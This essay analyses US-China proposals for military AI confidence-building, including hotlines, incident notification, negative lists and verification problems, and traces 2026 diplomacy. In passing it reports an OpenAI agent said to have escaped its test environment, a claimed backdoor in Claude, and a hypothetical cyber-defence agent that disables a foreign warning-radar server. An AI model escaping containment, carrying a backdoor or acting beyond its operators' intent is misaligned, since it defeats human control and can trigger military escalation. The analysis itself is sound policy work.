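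This standard is useful but has two gaps. First, a human on the loop may only be able to stop a machine that is already acting. For nuclear weapons, that would be weaker than the human decision Biden and Xi endorsed, and Sun doesn't say which arrangement nuclear command requires. Second, surveillance informs targeting, so a mistake by an unsupervised surveillance system could still reduce an officer's approval of a strike to the formality Sun warns about.

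### Kahl's list and the verification problem

Kahl proposes eight measures, which are far more concrete than Xiao's steps. Two extend the glossary work by adding a shared classification of AI failures and incidents and common definitions of dangerous AI-enabled military actions. The militaries would also exchange their principles for testing AI systems, though not the code, and notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms or other autonomous systems. They would agree on how to communicate when an AI system does something unintended, and protect their official channels from AI-generated fake messages. In peacetime encounters, such as one navy shadowing another, a human would have to authorize any use of weapons. Finally, each side would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command.

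In the drone example, the rule on human authorization might prevent the action phase if the operator had time to examine the image. An agreed way to report accidents would help in the response phase, when B is deciding whether to bomb the base. The open channels Xiao proposes would help there too, but she doesn't say who should call whom or what they should disclose.

Kahl doubts that the two countries could verify a broader agreement on where their militaries deploy AI. Arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot tell military from civilian technology, and AI has what he calls a "double-distinguishability problem." Software with military uses, such as a tool for cyberattacks, may be on civilian as well as military networks. It is also extremely difficult to tell which military drones or satellites contain AI.

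Photographs reveal little about a drone's software, so inspectors would have to examine the software itself. In doing so, they might also learn what the drone's sensors can detect and how to fool them. An inspection thorough enough to be convincing could therefore expose military secrets, and the next software update could still make its findings obsolete.

Mark Daley, a Canadian AI researcher, thinks this problem can make itself worse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) studies a hypothetical agreement to declare large AI training runs. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and the fear of spying grows. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. They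 failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive checks. The software in a drone is much easier to hide than a large training run, which needs big data centers and a lot of power.

Kahl's own list mostly avoids the problem because it regulates behavior and communication more than the contents of weapons. For example, the other side can observe an announced exercise without inspecting any drones. The promise of human authorization is an exception, because an outsider would find it very hard to confirm that a person had approved a shot.

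In a closing comment, Sisson accepted that the model does not cover the technical details or the full political setting. Sisson had wanted to give officials something between technical debates they cannot follow and abstract ones that make no progress. The model is meant to help people prepare for cooperation "when the time is right," not to predict crises. This partly answers Xiao, because experts can do such preparation while relations are bad. Sisson did not address the security dilemma directly or correct the misquotation.

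### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao writes that any confidence-building measures on AI governance require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, and that rebuilding trust is the only viable way forward. Read literally, this is circular, because it makes trust a condition for starting measures that are meant to produce it. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, defines confidence-building measures as actions states can take to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, and they exist largely because rivals distrust each other.

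Her April essay allows a more sensible reading, in which exchanges on less sensitive topics make each side more predictable, and trust gradually grows from that predictability. If trust is a result of the process, there is no obvious reason to delay military measures until it exists. By 2026, in an essay from CISS, she openly preferred incremental steps to grand bargains.

The Cold War record mostly counts against putting trust first. Yu (2022), in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*, examines the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years with simulated attacks and dangerous close-range maneuvers. Washington proposed talks in 1967, Moscow ignored the offer for more than two years, and the two navies signed rules in May 1972. Incidents fell substantially, although the countries remained enemies. Yu, a professor at Peking University,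 also gives some support to Xiao's side. The agreement came during détente, a period of reduced tension, and Yu thinks those conditions would be hard to reproduce between China and the United States. Yu also finds that the Cuban missile crisis left both leaderships with a minimum of trust, a shared belief that they must never fight a nuclear war. If this is what Xiao means by "basic" trust, she is asking for much less than dictionary definitions of trust require.

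Her emphasis on trust also fits a wider Chinese approach. Tong Zhao, in The Diplomat's *How to Engage China* (2011), observed that Americans try to build trust from the bottom up, through cooperation on small, specific issues, while the Chinese prefer to settle the political relationship first. Zhao warned that under the Chinese approach any political quarrel could derail nuclear talks. Something similar happened in August 2022. Yu recounts that when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled talks between theater commanders, defense policy talks and meetings on military safety at sea. Those channels are most useful when relations are bad. Xiao's advice to keep official channels open in a crisis is good, but she doesn't mention that her own government had recently cut some of them off.

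Some American analysts don't think trust is necessary. In a Brookings discussion with Hass, Kyle Chan said the United States and China could reduce shared AI risks without broad trust or strategic alignment. He was talking about risks from terrorists and other nonstate groups, though, where cooperation is easier than on limits to the countries' own weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) goes further and recommends military talks between "fierce rivals," but warns that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments, including a 2015 cybersecurity deal.

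Xiao could make a better argument by drawing on Kahl. Verification can substitute for trust, but much of military AI is very hard to verify. B can see whether A announced a drone exercise, so a notification rule needs little trust. If A promises that a human approves every shot, however, B has little evidence except A's word. Trust is therefore a reasonable condition for only some of Kahl's measures, and the two governments could start with notifications and accident reports now.

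## AI accidents mistaken for attacks, and the proposals of 2026

In 2025 Xiao called rebuilding trust the only viable way out of the security dilemma. By March 2026 she no longer expected it to happen soon. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called "strategic mutual trust" between the two countries in AI unrealistic and gave cooperation a smaller purpose, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation."

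She also contrasted Western and Chinese approaches to trust, much as Tong Zhao had in 2011. In Western security policy, she wrote, rules and transparency gradually produce trust, while in Chinese diplomacy trust more often comes first, and without it the risks of formal cooperation on sensitive technology can seem to outweigh the benefits. Xiao thinks AI weakens the Chinese view, because a system that gets out of control can cause harm across borders whether or not the governments trust each other. This was a real change from her advice in 2025, which had mostly put trust first.

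Xiao kept some of the older view. In May, she called trust "essential for stability" in *Beyond the AI Race* and hoped that small practical steps would rebuild a "minimal level" of it. In September, she wrote that progress in official talks would probably depend on a minimum of mutual confidence. She asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

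These statements are compatible if strategic trust means believing in a rival's good intentions and minimal trust means expecting an honest answer about an accident. But Xiao doesn't say how much trust is enough, so a government that wanted to cancel a meeting could always claim there was too little.

In June Xiao appeared with R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Track II dialogue, at a UN conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest." Xiao had taken a similar position in March.

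### How a fault could lead to retaliation

The main new argument in Xiao's 2026 essays is that one government could mistake another's AI accident for an attack. She had written in March of a "fear of strategic miscalculation," and in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) she warned that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent. Across the May and September essays the argument has five steps:

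1. An AI system fails because of a technical error, a hallucination, biased data or an unexpected interaction with another system.
2. The failure looks deliberate. A false warning or an unintended cyber action can resemble the start of an attack.
3. AI systems act fast, so officials have less time to find out what happened.
4. The two governments distrust each other, so officials favor the hostile explanation.
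5. One side retaliates, and an accident becomes a security crisis.

Xiao's one real case supports only the first step. She cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The incident shows that agents can do things their developers did not intend, but nobody mistook it for an attack by a state. The separate Track II series in Thailand better supports the fourth step. Participants there decided that neither government would believe that a software fault had killed its pilot.

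In a hypothetical case, country A uses an AI agent to defend its military networks and allows it to disable computers that attack them. A criminal gang attacks A through hijacked machines in country B. The agent traces the attack to a commercial server in B and shuts it down. A doesn't know that the server also carries data from B's missile-warning radars, and the shutdown causes B to lose radar coverage of part of the sky.

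By 2:05 B's cyber unit has traced the shutdown to A's military. A surprise attack might well begin this way, and B's generals don't know how long their other radars will keep working. At 2:15 they disperse their mobile missiles and jam one of A's military satellites. A loses contact with the satellite, sees missiles leaving their bases just afterward, and has to decide whether B is about to strike first.

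Xiao's proposals would act at different points in this story:

| Measure | When Xiao proposed it | What it could do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on terminology | May | Establish beforehand whether "defensive" action includes disabling a computer in another country |
| Joint or parallel scenario exercises | May | Give B's officers practice with a radar failure that turns out to be an accident |
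| Protected categories of critical infrastructure | September | Lead A to bar its agent from warning networks |
| Voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities | September | Lead A to withdraw the agent's permission to disable foreign computers |
| Incident notification | March, May and September | Let A tell B by 2:06 that the shutdown was unintended |
| Emergency contact points | September | Give A a named person in B to call, and B someone to question |

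The first four measures have to work before 2 a.m., because only notification and the contact points can help once the radar data disappear. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams already run scenario exercises. A government could also run a parallel exercise alone and compare conclusions with its rival later, without revealing how its officers make decisions.

A rule protecting certain infrastructure would be hard to apply, because A can't program its agent to avoid B's warning network without knowing which computers belong to it. If B supplies a list that includes commercial servers, it also gives A a list of targets. The two governments could instead protect a general category, such as "nuclear warning systems," but that wouldn't have stopped the agent in the example, which treated the computer it was shutting down as an ordinary server. A negative list would work better here. It could bar agents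 from disabling any foreign computer without a human order, so A wouldn't need to know what the computer does.

### What a message is worth

Notification doesn't remove the need for trust, because an attacker would also have reason to call and claim an accident. Suppose B's analysts put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 percent, and A then calls to say its agent malfunctioned. If an innocent government would make this call 90 percent of the time and an attacker 45 percent of the time, their estimate should fall only to 43 percent.

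Suppose that A also shuts down the agent and sends B its activity logs. An innocent government might manage both in time in half of cases, while an attacker might do so in only one case in 20, since it would be giving up its weapon. The chance that the incident was an attack would then fall to about 13 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a notification agreement should specify what evidence each side will provide. That evidence could reveal how A defends its networks, so A might refuse to send it. Xiao proposes communication mechanisms "especially where attribution is uncertain," but doesn't say what the messages should contain.

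### The September essay and non-state actors

CISS published the essay containing Xiao's fullest set of proposals on its website on September 3, 2026, three weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, and names no earlier outlet for it. Xiao organizes the essay around three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as harm to children or employment.

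She puts non-state misuse first and calls it the "clearest opportunity for early cooperation," but she later calls systemic risks the easiest area for the two governments to show goodwill. Under non-state misuse, she proposes work against AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes, compatible systems for watermarking AI output, and cooperation against terrorists and criminal groups. She also includes protected infrastructure and negative lists there, but these make more sense as limits on the governments' own actions, because terrorists wouldn't follow a voluntary list.

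She suggests addressing malfunctions through common approaches to testing, incident reporting and model release, and through regular meetings of a technical working group. She also wants the relevant agencies to designate emergency contact points as a first confidence-building measure, which could later grow into more formal crisis channels.

In the essay, Xiao mentions military applications only when summarizing American policy, and she doesn't discuss autonomous weapons or nuclear command. In May she had listed "autonomous military systems" among the dangers and suggested exploring confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. Her March, May and September essays discussed here all omit the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which she had called a valuable precedent the previous November.

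She may have been following the official agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the coming talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. It is sensible to start with a subject Washington had already chosen, but this leaves out the accidents between militaries that make her escalation argument most alarming.

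The September essay is more even-handed than those of 2025. Xiao still criticizes American sanctions and export controls, but she also notes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. Her examples of mutual suspicion include a report in a Chinese government database of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. These examples come closer to showing a real security dilemma than her earlier list of mostly American measures.

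### What Sisson and Jiang propose

A few days later, Brookings published proposals that deal directly with military AI. In *Advancing human control of military AI*, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, each give their own view. Both have taken part in the Track II dialogue, but the proposals are not Xiao's.

According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters story, Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI autonomously deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control," and a military hotline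 for AI incidents.

Sisson's proposed rules on cyberattacks go beyond the 2024 statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not attacks on the systems that inform it. However, a general could still order an AI-enabled attack on another country's warning radars. Colin Kahl's 2025 proposal was stricter, because each side would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all. Sisson's rules may be easier for militaries to accept, and they address the case that worries Xiao, an attack that no one ordered.

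Jiang argues for the hotline using a scenario similar to the hypothetical case above. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Over a hotline, the first government could say that the action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The last option would be useful in the hypothetical case, because A's officials might not yet know at 2:06 a.m. what their agent had done.

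Jiang wants the shared definition so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The separate definitions in the Chinese and American glossaries of 2024 show that this risk is real.

### Would anyone answer?

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that a hotline would work in a crisis. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts about a Chinese balloon that the United States believed was spying. AsiaOne quotes Freeman as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response. That may take days or longer, and junior officers have little freedom to act before then.

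In the example, B's generals retaliate after 15 minutes, so a channel that takes days to get an answer would be useless to them. Xiao's contact points avoid some of this problem. Agencies could use them for minor incidents, and officials who exchange routine reports every month would have more practice and perhaps more permission to speak. A technical agency might also find it less embarrassing to report a software fault than a military command would.

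Her proposal still depends on who has authority to speak. If an American agent caused the accident, a warning from Washington could work without a reply, as long as someone in Beijing read it and passed it on quickly. If a Chinese agent caused it, an official in Beijing would have to admit a fault to the Americans, probably before the leadership had agreed on an explanation. Freeman's objection applies fully in that case. The warning might also have to be passed from a civilian ministry to the officers watching the radar screens.

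Xiao recognizes part of this difficulty when she describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities know most about advanced AI while governments have the power to manage a crisis. But she doesn't say which agencies should have contact points or what their staff could disclose without asking first. Two of her CISS colleagues are more specific in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Sun Chenghao wants the governments to name the responsible departments and specify which incidents require notification, and Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. If the leaders approved such rules in advance and were willing to let officials follow them, an official could act at 2:06 a.m. without waiting for a political decision.

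### What the governments did in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, and a few days later China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump was less committal. He said in an interview, quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, that they had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to put them in place while competing.

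Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism during a round of trade talks in September. That was an unusual setting for discussing security risks. The dialogue was the first official exchange on AI since the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which Ryan Hass of the American Track II team called "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared.

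During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the United States and China agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts of the two agreements. The commitments are almost identical, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

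The incident channel resembles what Xiao had proposed three weeks earlier, but this doesn't show that she influenced it. American officials were already proposing a notification system, and several other Chinese experts had suggested similar steps in May. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers the agreements confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either side's development of AI.

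According to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026), the channel was also, for the time being, only an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical body. This is nearly the opposite of Xiao's plan for contact points between agencies. A vice premier can reach the top leadership faster than a duty officer, which may partly answer Freeman. But two officials responsible for economic policy would have to ask others what had happened to a radar network. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

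American experts had modest hopes for the November round. At a Brookings event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested that the governments begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including what was already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework, partly because negotiators lacked the data they needed.

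Washington did not follow Xiao's advice about restraint before talks. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later and discussed AI. One meeting between presidents doesn't prove her wrong, since officials may need calmer conditions for technical work. By December 5 neither government appeared to have announced that the separate November round of talks had taken place.

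On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only a statement by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The account doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons.

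The presidents do not appear to have reaffirmed the 2024 statement in its own words at any of these meetings. Bessent's version covers more, since it applies to major military actions, which certainly include nuclear launches. But it may require less, because a person who switches on an autonomous system is "involved" in what it does without controlling its decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding rests on an American official's description in a television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima clause, so the narrower 2024 promise is still the one that each government can cite to the other.
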